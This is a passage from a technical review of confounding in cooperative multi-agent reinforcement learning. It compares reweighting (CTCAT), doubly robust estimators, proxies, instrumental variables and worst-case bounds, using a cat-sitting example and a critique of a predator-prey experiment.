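(1 / N_π) · Σ_n S_πn · (N_π / N) / (N_πn / N_n) = Σ_n (S_πn / N_πn) · (N_n / N)

The right-hand side is the stratified estimate, so Theorem 4.3 does not let us estimate anything that we could not estimate from a table of counts. Reweighting does suit an agent that learns from one record at a time. It also has an advantage when the log contains the probability of each choice but not the partner's identity, because the weights need only the probabilities. Neither method can recover the mix of partners at deployment from training records.

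### Inverse-propensity and doubly robust estimators

CTCAT's weight is a version of inverse-propensity weighting, a standard statistical tool. *Causal Inference* traces it to Horvitz and Thompson, who proposed it in 1952 for surveys that sample people with unequal probabilities. The basic weight is 1 / p(π | n, θ). For behaviour 1, the weight is 4 for each kitten and 4/3 for each adult, so the 1,000 stays count as 2,000, as if every cat had received behaviour 1.

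*Propensity Score Methods in Health Technology Assessment* describes a "stabilised" form of the weight, which CTCAT uses. It replaces the 1 in the numerator with the overall share of the treatment. *Score-Based Methods for Selecting Direct Causes in Reweighted Distributions* (2026) lets the researcher choose any distribution of treatments for the numerator, provided that the data include all confounders. The choice matters in CTCAT because the algorithm multiplies rewards by the weights without dividing by the total weight. With a 1 in the numerator, a behaviour that the agent used in a tenth of all episodes would get a value ten times too high.

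The direct method is an alternative that uses a model to predict the reward for each partner and behaviour. Stratifying is its simplest form, with the cell averages as predictions. Dudík and colleagues note that the direct method can have a large bias if the model is poor, while inverse-propensity weighting can have a large variance. The doubly robust estimator combines the two. If m(n, π) is the predicted reward and I_k is 1 when record k used behaviour π and 0 otherwise, the estimate is:

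(1/N) · Σ_k [ m(n_k, π) + (I_k / p(π | n_k, θ)) · (y_k − m(n_k, π)) ]

The estimator starts with the prediction for every partner and adds a weighted average of the prediction errors. It is unbiased if either the predictions or the propensities are accurate. Alice's records for behaviour 1, whose causal value is 0.50, show why:

| Predicted success | Propensities | Average prediction | Correction | Estimate |
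|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% for every cat (wrong) | 0.25 and 0.75 (right) | 0.60 | −0.10 | 0.50 |
| 30% and 70% (right) | 0.5 for every cat (wrong) | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 60% for every cat (wrong) | 0.5 for every cat (wrong) | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |

If both inputs are wrong, the full bias can remain. If Alice used counts for both, the estimator would have no advantage over stratifying. It is more useful when partners differ in many ways and both the rewards and the propensities must be estimated with models. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2011), an earlier paper on the method, concludes that it "virtually always improves" on inverse-propensity weighting.

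### Behaviours never tried with some partners

Both corrections require each behaviour to have been used with each type of partner. Suppose Alice had used behaviour 2 with 750 of her 1,000 kittens but never with an adult cat. Stratifying would leave an empty cell, which she would notice. CTCAT would return a number without a warning, because it calculates weights only for pairs that occur.

Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, prove that the bias of inverse-propensity weighting is then minus the expected reward from the untried choices. In effect, the estimator gives them a reward of zero. The value is too low if the missing rewards are positive and too high if they are negative, so the result depends on how the designer scores success and failure:

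| Scoring | Behaviour 1, estimated | Behaviour 2, estimated | Behaviour 2, true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success 1, failure 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Success 0, failure −1 | −0.5 | −0.3 | −0.4 |

The estimate for behaviour 1 is correct in both rows, because Alice used it with both ages. Behaviour 2 looks worse than behaviour 1 in the first row and better in the second, although the stays are the same. If Alice divided by the total weight, the estimate for behaviour 2 would instead be 40%, its success rate with kittens. That is too low because adults are easier to please, and it would be too high if they were harder to please.

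More data of the same kind does not help. In an example from Sachdeva and colleagues, all rewards lie between −1 and 0, and a learner with unlimited data may choose a policy worth −0.7 over one worth −0.1. They suggest forbidding untried actions, filling the gaps with predicted rewards, or restricting the learner to policies that rarely use untried actions. Restricting the policies worked particularly well in their experiments. An agent that needs one behaviour for a whole type may be better off collecting some episodes with the missing pairing, if it still can.

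### Very large weights

If overlap exists but is thin, the estimate is noisy. The effective sample size measures how much information remains after weighting:

(Σ w)² / Σ w²

For behaviour 1 in the original records, the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to 250 × 4 + 750 × 4/9 ≈ 1,333. The effective sample size is therefore 1,000² / 1,333 = 750. Correcting the bias reduces the precision of Alice's estimate about as much as losing a quarter of her stays would.

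The estimate gets noisier quickly as the propensity falls. Suppose she had used behaviour 1 with 1% of kittens and 99% of adults. Ten kittens would then get a weight of 50 each, and the effective sample size would be about 40. Each additional satisfied kitten owner would raise the estimate by five percentage points. This noise can make the estimate too high or too low.

Analysts often cap the largest weights to reduce noise, but the cap adds bias. In this example, the causal value is 50% and the naive value is about 70%. With a cap of 10, Alice can expect an estimate of 63% if she divides by the total weight, because the cap brings back much of the original confounding. If she multiplies the rewards by the weights as CTCAT does, she can expect 38%, because the capped weights average less than one.

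*Observed Clinical and Operational Factors Are Associated with Biomarker Test Utilization* uses weighting to estimate how often blood tests would be positive if doctors ordered them for all patients with a respiratory virus test, rather than for some. For CK-MB, a marker of heart damage, weighting raised the estimate from 8.0% to 11.1%, but the effective sample size was only 1,363 out of 4,608, and the largest weight was 35.7. Capping the most extreme 1% of weights at each end lowered the estimate to 8.6%, which removed most of the correction. For BNP, another heart marker, 626 episodes had an estimated chance of testing below 1%, and doctors had ordered the test in only three of them, so those three results have to represent the whole group.

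### Partners who adapt

The instance has to describe the partner as it was before the agent acted. If it includes the partner's later conduct, both corrections can remove part of the effect they should measure, just as Alice would if she compared settled cats only with other settled cats. They then undervalue a behaviour that makes partners more cooperative and overvalue one that makes them less cooperative.

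This mistake is easy to make if a program sorts partners into instances using recordings of whole episodes. It is safer to sort them by identity, or by their behaviour before the agent starts to act. In one experiment by Xing and colleagues, the agent stands still while it observes its partner, so its choice of behaviour cannot influence the observations.

Random pairing can also mislead when partners adapt to the agent. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, describe a repeated game in which the agent chooses between actions a₁ and a₂. The partner begins with a move that gives the agent 2 for a₁ and 0 for a₂. If the agent ever plays a₂, the partner switches permanently to a safe move that gives the agent 1 for either action. An agent that always plays a₁ gets 2 per round, but one that chooses at random in every round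 soon triggers the switch, so a₁ has no advantage in almost all of its records. With partners like this, the agent should draw one behaviour at random and keep it for the whole relationship.

Loftin and Oliehoek distinguish two measures of what an agent has lost, external regret and adaptive regret. External regret is how much more another action would have earned if the partner's moves had stayed the same. After the switch it is zero, since a₁ and a₂ both earn 1 against the safe move. Adaptive regret is how much more another action would have earned if the partner could have responded differently from the beginning, and it is 1 per round. Learning the causal value of a behaviour with an adaptive partner requires adaptive regret.

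Short trials undervalue behaviours that a partner needs time to get used to, even if the partner forgives mistakes. Fictitious play, for example, is a simple learning rule in which a player responds to how often the other has taken each action in the past. If the agent has played a₁ for 100 rounds, a partner that follows this rule will not switch to the move that suits a₂ until the agent has played a₂ for more than 100 rounds. A trial of 50 rounds would give a₂ a score of 0, although it earns 2 per round in the long run.

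Loftin and Oliehoek also prove that in some games, no learning algorithm can do as well as the best fixed action with every partner, even if each action's long-run payoff does not depend on what the agent did earlier. The partner can keep extending the time the agent has to stick with an action before that payoff becomes apparent. Random pairing can still give the right average for trials of a given length, but no length is long enough to reveal the long-run payoff with every partner.

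### A different mix at deployment

Stratifying and CTCAT both estimate a behaviour's value for the mix of partners in training. The estimate is too high for deployment if partners with whom the behaviour does well are more common in training than in deployment, and too low if they are less common. If 80% of Alice's future cats were kittens, the behaviours would succeed 38% and 48% of the time, not the estimated 50% and 60%, but her ranking of them would still be right.

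If she knows the future mix, she can weight the cells of a stratified table by it. To reweight instead, she would divide each instance's future share by its share under the behaviour, p(n | π, θ). The population mix no longer cancels, so CTCAT's two sets of propensities are not enough on their own.

### Tasks with several steps

Theorem 4.3 applies to a behaviour that the agent chooses once and judges by its final outcome. Xing and colleagues say that CTCAT extends naturally to temporal-difference and policy-gradient methods, which can learn from each step of a longer task, but they do not derive the extension. Multiplying only the reward may fail with these methods.

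Temporal-difference methods, which include standard Q-learning, update the value of a choice using the immediate reward plus the estimated value of the next state. Suppose Alice chooses a behaviour on the first day, sees on the second day whether the cat is content, and gets the customer's feedback at the end. Content cats always lead to good feedback and the others never do. The first day's reward is zero, so multiplying it by a weight changes nothing. The learner correctly gives "content" a value of 1 and "not content" a value of 0. It then values each behaviour by how often it led to contentment in the raw records, which is 60% for behaviour 1 and 50% for behaviour 2. The correction has no effect because the confounding enters through the next state rather than the reward.

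This case has two simple solutions. The learner can multiply the episode's total reward by the weight, which reduces the task to a single choice with a single outcome. Or it can apply the weight to the entire first-day update, including the value of the next state. Both solutions give 50% and 60%.

If the agent makes a new choice at every step, the weight must cover every choice. Medical researchers face the same problem with treatments that change over time. *Investigating the causal effect of socioeconomic status on quality of care* uses a stabilised weight that multiplies one factor per time point. Each factor is the probability of the current treatment given earlier treatments and the patient's starting condition, divided by its probability given everything recorded up to that point. This can also work for partners who adapt, because the weight adjusts each choice only for what came before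 it. Overlap must hold at every step, which means that each treatment needs a probability above zero for every history that occurs, as *Impact of Near‐Positivity Violations on IPTW‐Estimated Marginal Structural Survival Models* explains.

These products become unstable in long tasks. For behaviour 1 in Alice's shop, the effective sample size was 75% of the actual number of stays. If ten successive choices had independent weights with the same spread, the effective sample size would fall to 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%, of the actual number, so 1,000 episodes would carry only as much information as about 56.

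## What can be done when partner differences are not recorded

CTCAT relies on what Xing and colleagues call unconfoundedness, which means that the records must identify the partner instance and that it must be the only confounder. If Alice records each partner only as "cat", every weight is 1 and CTCAT returns the naive values. Stratifying does no better, because her table has only one row.

Recording a partner's identity accounts for all of the partner's lasting traits, including those nobody has thought of, but not for things that change between meetings, such as how tired the partner is.

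Random pairing needs no record of partner traits, and a learner that has all the information the agent acted on can condition on it. The problem is harder when an existing log lacks something that the agent or person acted on. An analyst can then try to infer the missing trait, adjust for the partner's own actions, find an instrumental variable, or report a range of possible values instead of a single estimate.

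### Inferring the partner from its conduct

A partner's actions are often in the log even when its identity is not. Zorzi, Castellini and colleagues (2025), in *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork*, use them to infer each partner's type. "Seldonian" methods return a policy only if it meets a stated constraint with a chosen probability, for example that a warehouse robot rarely collides with others. The designer supplies past interactions, the policies the agent used in them, some candidate policies and a list of possible partner types. The algorithm then works as follows:

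1. Split the data into two parts.
2. In the first part, assign each partner the type that makes its recorded actions most likely, which is the θ with the highest Σ log p(partner's action | state, θ).
3. Use these types, and counts of how the state changed, to predict the results of each candidate policy.
4. Correct the predictions on the second part with a doubly robust estimator, and calculate a lower confidence bound for each candidate.
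5. Return the best candidate whose bound meets the constraint, or report that there is no solution.

The method assumes that a partner's probability of taking an action may depend on the current state but not on the agent's policy, and that it stays the same after the data are collected. To evaluate a new policy, the algorithm divides the probability of the recorded actions under that policy by their probability under the old one. The partners' action probabilities are the same in both, so they cancel, leaving only the probabilities of the agent's own actions.

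If the algorithm infers the wrong type, its estimates become noisier but not biased, because the propensities are known. However, these propensities depend only on the recorded state, so the method doesn't cover an agent that chose its behaviour because of a hidden partner trait.

Zorzi and colleagues tested the algorithm with simulated partners on a coordination game called Chain World, a two-player version of Blackjack, and a foraging task. In Chain World it never returned a policy that broke the constraint, whereas a version without the safety check returned one in 10% to 25% of cases. In foraging it found an acceptable policy about 75% of the time, but needed 10,000 episodes to do so. The partners' true policies were always on the list of types, and the partners stayed the same throughout each data set. A log with a new partner in every episode would contain much less evidence about each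 partner.

Errors in the inferred trait matter more if the analyst uses it to correct for confounding. Suppose Alice chose her routines by each cat's age but didn't record it. She did record which cats hid during their first hour, as 80% of kittens and 20% of adults do. If she counts every cat that hid as a kitten and every other cat as an adult, she gets 20% of the ages wrong. Under behaviour 1, the group she counts as kittens contains 200 kittens and 150 adults, and 165 of these 350 stays succeed, a rate of 0.47. The group she counts as adults contains 600 adults and 50 kittens, and its success rate is 0.67. The average of the two rates is 0.57, but the causal value is 0.50.

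| Ages misread | Behaviour 1, adjusted | Behaviour 2, adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 10% | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| 20% | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| 50% (pure guessing) | 0.60 | 0.50 |

The ranking is wrong whenever she misreads more than about 12% of ages. More observation can help if it gives her independent signs of age. With three such signs, each right 80% of the time, a majority vote is wrong about 10% of the time, which is just below the 12% limit. Watching the same shy adult hide for three hours does not give her three independent signs.

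Type-based agents often hold probabilities instead of firm labels, but this can make the result worse. If Alice counts each cat that hid as 80% kitten and 20% adult, and the reverse for the others, her estimates for the two behaviours are 0.59 and 0.51. Overall, 80% of the cats that hid were kittens, but the share was 57% under behaviour 1 and 92% under behaviour 2. Her choice of behaviour was also evidence of the cat's age, and she didn't use it when she set the probabilities.

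If Alice knows the error rate, perhaps from a sample of cats whose owners she can phone, she can correct her counts. Let K be the true number of kittens among the 1,000 stays under behaviour 1. Then 0.8K + 0.2(1,000 − K) = 350, so K is 250. The same calculation for the successes gives 75, which recovers the original row of her table. This works only if she misreads ages equally often under both behaviours and whether or not the customer was satisfied.

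A second sign can replace the known error rate. Suppose 80% of kittens and 20% of adults also chase a piece of string on arrival, and that chasing and hiding are unrelated among cats of the same age. Alice can group the cats by the string and compare how many hid with how many customers were pleased:

| | Behaviour 1: hid | Behaviour 1: pleased | Behaviour 2: hid | Behaviour 2: pleased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
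| Chased the string | 54.3% | 47.1% | 75.4% | 43.1% |
| Did not chase it | 24.6% | 66.9% | 45.7% | 62.9% |

Under both behaviours, satisfaction falls by two thirds of a point for each extra point of hiding. Half of all her cats hid, so she calculates satisfaction under each behaviour at 50% hiding. This gives 47.1 + (54.3 − 50) × 2/3 = 50% for behaviour 1 and 43.1 + (75.4 − 50) × 2/3 = 60% for behaviour 2. These are the causal values, although she never learned the age of any cat or how reliable either sign was.

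Such signs are called proxies, and the line connecting the proxy to the outcome is a simple case of a bridge function. Liao and colleagues estimate bridge functions from several data sets at once, each of which may lack something the others contain. Their method could in principle use partner traits, but they did not develop it for partners.

Tests of these ideas in single-agent tasks are encouraging. In *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025) built tasks with hidden confounders, including versions of Blackjack and the grid game FrozenLake. Their method CAE-PPO, which infers the confounder from the agent's trajectories, closed 101% of the gap between ordinary training and training with the confounder revealed. Another method, PACE, adjusts offline data with a proxy and raised the reward by 65% under confounding. However, a designer who builds both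 the task and the method can make sure that the confounder leaves clear traces, and differences between real partners may not leave such traces.

### Adjusting for partners' simultaneous actions

Sometimes a hidden factor affects the result only through what the partner does. Suppose two robots meet in a corridor and pass safely if both keep left or both keep right. An unrecorded local custom leads both to keep left in 45% of meetings and both to keep right in another 45%. In the remaining 10% they choose differently and get stuck. In the log, robots that kept left got through 90% of the time. But if an engineer made one robot always keep left, it would get through only 50% of the time, because its partner would still keep left in half of the meetings.

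The bias follows the path agent's action ← custom → partner's action → result. The agent's record of past events cannot block this path, because the partner acts at the same moment as the agent. Ghosh (2026), in *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations*, gives a "multi-agent sequential backdoor condition" under which the analyst can block it with the partner's action. If a is the agent's action, b the partner's, h the history and s′ the next state, the adjustment is:

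P(s′ | do(a), h) = Σ_b P(s′ | a, b, h) · P(b | h)

The analyst finds the result of each pair of agent and partner actions after a given history, then weights it by how often the partner takes its action after that history, regardless of the agent's action. In the corridor, this gives 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5 = 0.5, or 50%.

Ghosh's proof needs two main assumptions. The hidden intent must have no further influence on the next state once the history and everyone's actions are given, and the agents must choose at the same time, without reacting to each other within the step. The data must also contain the relevant pairs of actions. If the robots had always followed the custom, the log would contain no case of one going left and the other right.

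The first assumption limits the formula's use against type confounding. It would hold for Alice's cats only if everything that makes kittens harder to please appeared in their recorded actions, such as scratching the furniture. The formula also covers only a single step. When an analyst chains several steps together, an agent's earlier actions are evidence of a shared custom only if the agent chose them, not if an engineer imposed them.

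Ghosh tested learned models of the environment on three simulated tasks. In Two-Door, agents open two doors in order. In Navigation, they reach goals without colliding, and in Giveway, two agents swap ends of a corridor too narrow for both. The training data came from expert agents whose actions were partly randomised, with chance making up between 1% and 99% of the influence on them. Models trained on more random actions predicted better when the agents later followed unfamiliar, adversarial policies. In Navigation, the prediction error fell by up to a factor of 100, and the improvement held with two, three and four agents.

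These results are better evidence for random actions than for the adjustment. Ghosh's method discovers a causal graph and then restricts the model to the connections in it. Across 1,240 trained models, those with better graphs also made better predictions, with a correlation of 0.62. But the correlation disappeared among models trained with the same amount of randomness, because randomness had improved both the graphs and the predictions. A model without any graph did equally well on the same data. The graph helped in some cases where agents saw only part of their surroundings. In a stretched version of Two-Door, the error with the graph was 0.53 times the error without it.

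Randomness also has drawbacks. In Giveway, it can break up the cooperation that the model is supposed to learn from. When Ghosh rearranged the layout of the tasks, the error of models trained with the most randomness rose to 5.3 times its original level, compared with 1.9 times for those trained with the least. All of these tests measured how well a model predicted the next state, not whether it would rank behaviours correctly for a type of partner.

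### Using an instrument

An instrument is a variable that changes the agent's behaviour but is unrelated to the hidden trait and affects the outcome only through the behaviour. Suppose a helper comes to Alice's shop on randomly chosen days and makes it easier to give the cats company, which is behaviour 1. The helper has no other effect on the cats. Alice's choices still depend on age:

| | No helper | Helper |
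|---|---|---|
| Kittens given behaviour 1 | 10% | 40% |
| Adults given behaviour 1 | 60% | 90% |
| All cats given behaviour 1 | 35% | 65% |
| Customers pleased | 56.5% | 53.5% |

Together, the two kinds of day give exactly her original, confounded records. The helper raises the use of behaviour 1 by 30 points and lowers satisfaction by 3 points. Dividing the second change by the first gives −3/30 = −0.10, the true difference between behaviours 1 and 2. Alice can calculate this from the last two rows without knowing any cat's age.

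The division also magnifies the noise. With 1,000 stays on each kind of day, the standard error is about 0.075, and the 95% interval runs from −0.25 to +0.05. She would need more than 4,000 stays to expect an interval that excludes zero. The estimate applies only to cats whose routine the helper changes. This doesn't matter here because the effect is the same for both ages, but it would if kittens and adults responded differently.

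In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Human-Guided Human-Machine Interaction with Private Information*, Fu, Qi and colleagues (2022) study a cooperative game in which a human and a machine take turns, as when a person trains a chatbot to satisfy customers. The human's log lacks the machine's private information, such as its weak points. Fu and colleagues therefore use the machine's previous action as an instrument for the human's next one, since it affects what the human does.

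This instrument breaks one of the usual rules, because the chatbot's previous answer can directly affect the customer's satisfaction. Fu and colleagues replace the rule with a set of "orthogonality conditions". The hidden information may affect both how likely good outcomes are overall and which action the human tends to take. But if it changes how much an action helps, that change must be uncorrelated with its effect on the human's choices. If it changes how strongly the instrument influences the human, that change must be uncorrelated with its effect on the outcome.

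The helper example meets these conditions. Kittens are harder to please and get behaviour 1 less often, but behaviour 2 has the same ten-point advantage for kittens and adults, and the helper has the same 30-point influence. The conditions would fail if the helper swayed Alice's choice more for kittens than for adults. Fu and colleagues' method takes data that meet the conditions and returns a policy for each player. They prove that this pair of policies approaches the best available pair as the data grow.

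*Strategic Decision-Making in the Presence of Information Asymmetry* (Yu, Yang and Fan, 2022) studies a principal who deals with a series of agents with private types. For example, a shop recommends a product and each customer buys whatever they prefer. The customer's hidden taste affects both the purchase and the shop's revenue, which confounds the relationship between the two. The recommendation can serve as an instrument because it influences the purchase but is unrelated to a newly arrived customer's taste.

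Let s be the state, a the principal's action, o the observed response and r the reward. The true reward function R then satisfies:

E[R(s, a, o) − r | s, a] = 0

Yu and colleagues' algorithm, PLAN, collects the models that roughly fit this equation and a similar one for the next state. It then chooses the policy whose worst result across these models is best. Yu and colleagues prove that, with K recorded trajectories, this policy falls short of the best one by an amount proportional to 1/√K. To plan for a particular group of agents, the principal must already know how common each type is in that group and how each type responds.

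This problem differs slightly from type confounding. Yu and colleagues correct for a hidden type that affects the partner's response, but their method requires the principal's action to be independent of that type. Alice chose her routines according to the cat's age, so her routine cannot be the instrument. PLAN would suit an agent that acts only on recorded information and learns from its partners' confounded responses.

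Both papers also assume that the hidden information does not carry over from one step to the next. Fu and colleagues assume that it is "memoryless", or independent of the past given the currently observed variables. Yu and colleagues assume that the types at different steps are independent of each other and of earlier states and actions. Their assumption is natural when each step involves a new customer. They argue that it can also hold when the agent stays the same, as with a job applicant whose interviews test leadership and technical skill separately. But an applicant's skills may well be correlated, and a teammate's skill or patience usually lasts for the whole episode.

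If a partner's hidden trait persists, the partner's previous action is evidence of it. Suppose half of all partners are skilled, and skilled partners make a risky opening move 80% of the time, while unskilled partners do so 20% of the time. After a risky opening, the chance that the partner is skilled is 80%. The opening is therefore correlated with the hidden trait and cannot be a valid instrument for the agent's next action.

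Using a bad instrument can produce a larger error than using none. Suppose Alice used hiding as an instrument in her original records. Among cats that did not hide, behaviour 1 was used in 65% of stays and the customer was pleased in 65.5%. For cats that hid, the figures were 35% and 44.5%. The estimated effect of behaviour 1 would be (65.5 − 44.5)/(65 − 35) = +0.70. The naive comparison gives +0.10 and the true effect is −0.10, so using the instrument would increase the error from 0.20 to 0.80.

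When the partner stays the same, the instrument should come from outside the partnership. It could be the helper's rota, or a software update that reached agents in random order and made one behaviour more common. The instrument then needs to be drawn only once per episode, however long the partner's trait lasts.

### Accepting a range of values

Without a proxy or an instrument, the data may be compatible with many causal values. Alice used behaviour 1 in half of her stays, and it worked in 60% of them. She doesn't know how often it would have worked in the other half. If it had always failed there, its causal value would be 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, and if it had always succeeded, the value would be 0.80. By the same reasoning, the value of behaviour 2 is between 0.25 and 0.75. These ranges contain the true values of 0.50 and 0.60, but they overlap so much that Alice can't tell which behaviour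 is better, and more stays would not narrow them.

Alice can narrow the range if she is willing to limit how strong the hidden trait could be. If the trait has two values and the same effect under both behaviours, multiplying the first two columns below gives the largest possible bias in behaviour 1's apparent ten-point lead:

| Largest difference in how common the trait is | Largest effect on satisfaction | True lead of behaviour 1 |
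|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 20 points | +8 to +12 |
| 25 points | 40 points | 0 to +20 |
| 50 points | 40 points | −10 to +30 |

This sensitivity analysis shows how strong a hidden trait would have to be to reverse her conclusion, but not which row is right. If she has ever compared two kinds of cat under the same routine, she has some idea of how large the effect on satisfaction can be. The last row describes her actual cats, and the true value is at the lower end of its range.

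Worst-case learning turns the lower end of such a range into a policy. Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, extend the first calculation to tasks with many steps. They consider a learner that watches a demonstrator who can see more than the learner can. For state s and action a, their lower bound Q on the long-run value is:

Q(s, a) = P(a | s) · [average reward + γ · average future value] + P(not a | s) · [r_min + γ · worst future value]

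Here r_min is the lowest possible reward and γ is the discount on later rewards. The first bracket covers the cases where the demonstrator took action a. For the other cases, the bound uses the lowest reward followed by the worst possible next state. For each recorded step, Li and colleagues' algorithm, Causal DQN, applies the ordinary update to the action the demonstrator took and the worst-case update to all the others. It estimates the worst next state by sampling states at random and taking the one with the lowest value.

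Li and colleagues tested Causal DQN on twelve Atari games. They first mapped which parts of the screen a strong, pre-trained demonstrator relied on, then hid some of those parts from the learners. In Pong, for example, the learners could not see the opponent. The demonstrator tended to hit the ball towards the centre only when the opponent was stuck in a corner, so central shots looked better in the data than they were. Causal DQN instead learned to aim for the corners, which the scripted opponent could not reach.

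Each learner trained for a million steps, with five runs per game. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the demonstrator scores 1, the average scores were:

| Learner | Average score |
|---|---|
| Causal DQN | 1.04 |
| Standard DQN, learning from its own play on the masked screen | 0.13 |
| Standard DQN, learning from the demonstrator | 0.10 |
| DQN with memory, learning from the demonstrator | 0.09 |

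Causal DQN beat the demonstrator in seven of the twelve games, even though it saw less of the screen. In Pong it scored 21.0, and the standard DQN that learned from the same demonstrator scored −20.8.

Confounding is probably not the only reason for the gap. The DQN that learned from its own play had no confounded data, yet it did almost as badly as the other two. Li and colleagues report that that DQN starts to improve only after about three million steps. The worst-case update also lowers the value of actions the demonstrator rarely took, which pushes the learner towards imitating an expert. The comparison did not include a learner that only copied the demonstrator, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from imitation.

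This tendency can be harmful when the recorded behaviour is not expert. In Alice's shop, the lower bounds are 0.30 for behaviour 1 and 0.25 for behaviour 2, so a worst-case learner would wrongly choose behaviour 1. The bound for behaviour 1 is still correct, since it does please at least 30% of customers, but a higher lower bound does not mean that a behaviour is better. The bound is higher for behaviours that were common in the data and seemed to work.

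The theory behind Causal DQN also assumes that the environment draws a new hidden factor at every step. A partner's lasting trait breaks this assumption, so the lower bound might not hold. The method still worked in Pong, where the hidden opponent's position also carries over from one moment to the next, but that is one game with a scripted opponent. Li and colleagues leave tasks with several learning agents to future work.

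### Evidence from tests with partners

| Approach | What the analyst needs | Tests so far |
|---|---|---|
| Infer the partner, then adjust | Signs of the trait from before the agent acted, and either their error rate or a second independent sign | Simulated partners for type inference, and single-agent tasks for confounding |
| Adjust for simultaneous actions | Every agent's actions, including some unusual combinations | Teams of two to four simulated agents |
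| Use an instrument | Something that changed the agent's behaviour but was unrelated to the partner | Mathematical proofs for games with private information |
| Accept a range | Limits on the outcome or on the strength of the hidden trait | Twelve Atari games, some with scripted opponents |

Only Zorzi and colleagues and Ghosh tested their methods with cooperative partners, all of them simulated. Neither test included a varied group of partners whose hidden differences had influenced which behaviour the agent used. The Atari demonstrator did act on information that the learner lacked, but it was playing against opponents.

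## Judging whether a correction works

An agent's ordinary records contain naive values but not causal ones, so they aren't enough to judge a correction. A test needs a case where the causal value is known from another source. Xing and colleagues built one in simulation, and also applied CTCAT, their reweighting method, to two sets of published records. These experiments are the main direct evidence on type confounding.

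### The predator-prey experiment

In the simulation, two predators hunt four prey on a 20×20 grid whose opposite edges connect. Each prey moves at random inside its own 4×4 enclosure. The predators catch a prey by surrounding it together, so they must pursue the same one. Each predator has a private list of the prey it will pursue. It receives +1 when the two catch a prey on its list, and −1 if the episode ends without such a catch. An episode lasts at most 300 steps.

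The learning agent controls one predator, but it doesn't learn how to hunt. Xing and colleagues trained predators with different lists in advance, and the agent only chooses which of four to use. These are the four behaviours. The partner type has two known members, K1 and K2, and a third, U, that the agent meets only in the final test. The success rates, with each predator's list of prey in brackets, were:

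| Partner | Behaviour 1 (prey 1, 2, 3) | Behaviour 2 (prey 2, 3) | Behaviour 3 (prey 2) | Behaviour 4 (prey 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K1 (prey 1, 4) | 40% | 5% | 0% | 1% |
| K2 (prey 1, 2, 3) | 96% | 88% | 76% | 57% |
| U (prey 1, 2, 4) | 73% | 39% | 64% | 1% |

Behaviour 1 is best with every partner because it is the only behaviour that pursues prey 1, which is on all three partners' lists. K2 is far easier to work with than K1, whatever the agent does. The partners therefore share a best response but differ greatly in difficulty, as Alice's cats do.

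The training data was a replay buffer of 10,000 interactions with K1 and K2. In the even version, each behaviour met both partners equally often. In each of three skewed versions, behaviour 1 met mostly K1, while one rival behaviour met mostly K2. The published table gives the common pairings a share of 0.23 each and the rare ones 0.03. These figures are rounded, since the even version shows 0.12 in eight cells that must each hold 0.125. Shares of 0.225 and 0.025 fit best, which means that behaviour 1 met K1 in 90% of its episodes. When the skew favours behaviour 2, the naive values are:

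- Behaviour 1: 0.9 × 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.96 = 0.46
- Behaviour 2: 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.88 = 0.80

With the shares as printed, the second figure is 0.78. The causal values, with K1 and K2 equally common, are 0.68 and 0.47. The same calculation for each version of the buffer gives:

| Skew favours | Behaviour 1 | Behaviour 2 | Behaviour 3 | Behaviour 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | **0.68** | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
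| Behaviour 2 | 0.46 | **0.80** | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Behaviour 3 | 0.46 | 0.47 | **0.68** | 0.29 |
| Behaviour 4 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.38 | **0.51** |

Each behaviour has about 2,500 records, so the standard error of each value is about one percentage point, which is too small for chance to explain the reversals.

Xing and colleagues trained six learners on these buffers. Four were existing methods: LIAM, MeLIBA, ODITS and FIAM, a version of LIAM that also receives the partner's private observations. The other two were CTCAT, built on a recurrent Q-network, and the same network trained without CTCAT's weights. In the test, the agent stood still for a few steps and watched its partner, then used the behaviour its network had picked most often.

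CTCAT's choices stayed consistent across all four buffers, while those of the four existing methods and the unweighted network shifted with the skew. The comparison with the unweighted network is the most informative, because only the weights differ. When the skew favours behaviour 2, CTCAT multiplies behaviour 1's rewards by 5/9 with K1 and by 5 with K2. Behaviour 1's estimated success rate is then 0.9 × 0.40 × 5/9 + 0.1 × 0.96 × 5 = 0.68, which is the causal value.

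### Weaknesses of the predator-prey test

The experimenters imposed the skew, so the results do not show how often or how strongly ordinary training links behaviour to partner. Their 90% to 10% split is severe. If s is the share of behaviour 1's episodes with K1, and also the share of behaviour 2's episodes with K2, the naive values are 0.96 − 0.56s for behaviour 1 and 0.05 + 0.83s for behaviour 2. These are equal at about s = 0.65, so behaviour 1 would still have the higher naive value if the buffer had a 60% to 40% split.

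According to the appendix, interactions with "sub-optimal outcomes" had a higher chance of entering the buffer. This is probably a loose description of the skew, because the published shares depend only on the partner and the behaviour. If the outcome itself did affect selection, CTCAT's weights would not correct for it.

CTCAT also had the training partners' identities, whereas LIAM and the others had to infer information about their partners from observations. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could in theory avoid the bias by comparing the behaviours separately for each partner, but they did not test one that does. The experiment supports using partner identities, but it gives no reason to prefer CTCAT to a table of each behaviour's average result with each partner.

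A second experiment was meant to show that more data does not solve the problem. With the skew in favour of behaviour 2, the agent watched its partner for 5, 10 or 15 steps before choosing, while a well-trained pair needs about 16 steps to finish the task. Watching for longer raised the share of correct choices by about ten percentage points for most of the uncorrected methods, but they remained about 40 points behind CTCAT.

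Observing the partner for longer can help the agent tell K1 from K2, and an agent that could do so perfectly would no longer confuse the partner's difficulty with the behaviour's merit. More training records, by contrast, would not change the bias. The ten-point gain may be partly due to the longer observation. The experiment shows that 15 steps were not enough for these learners, which is a narrower result than the one claimed.

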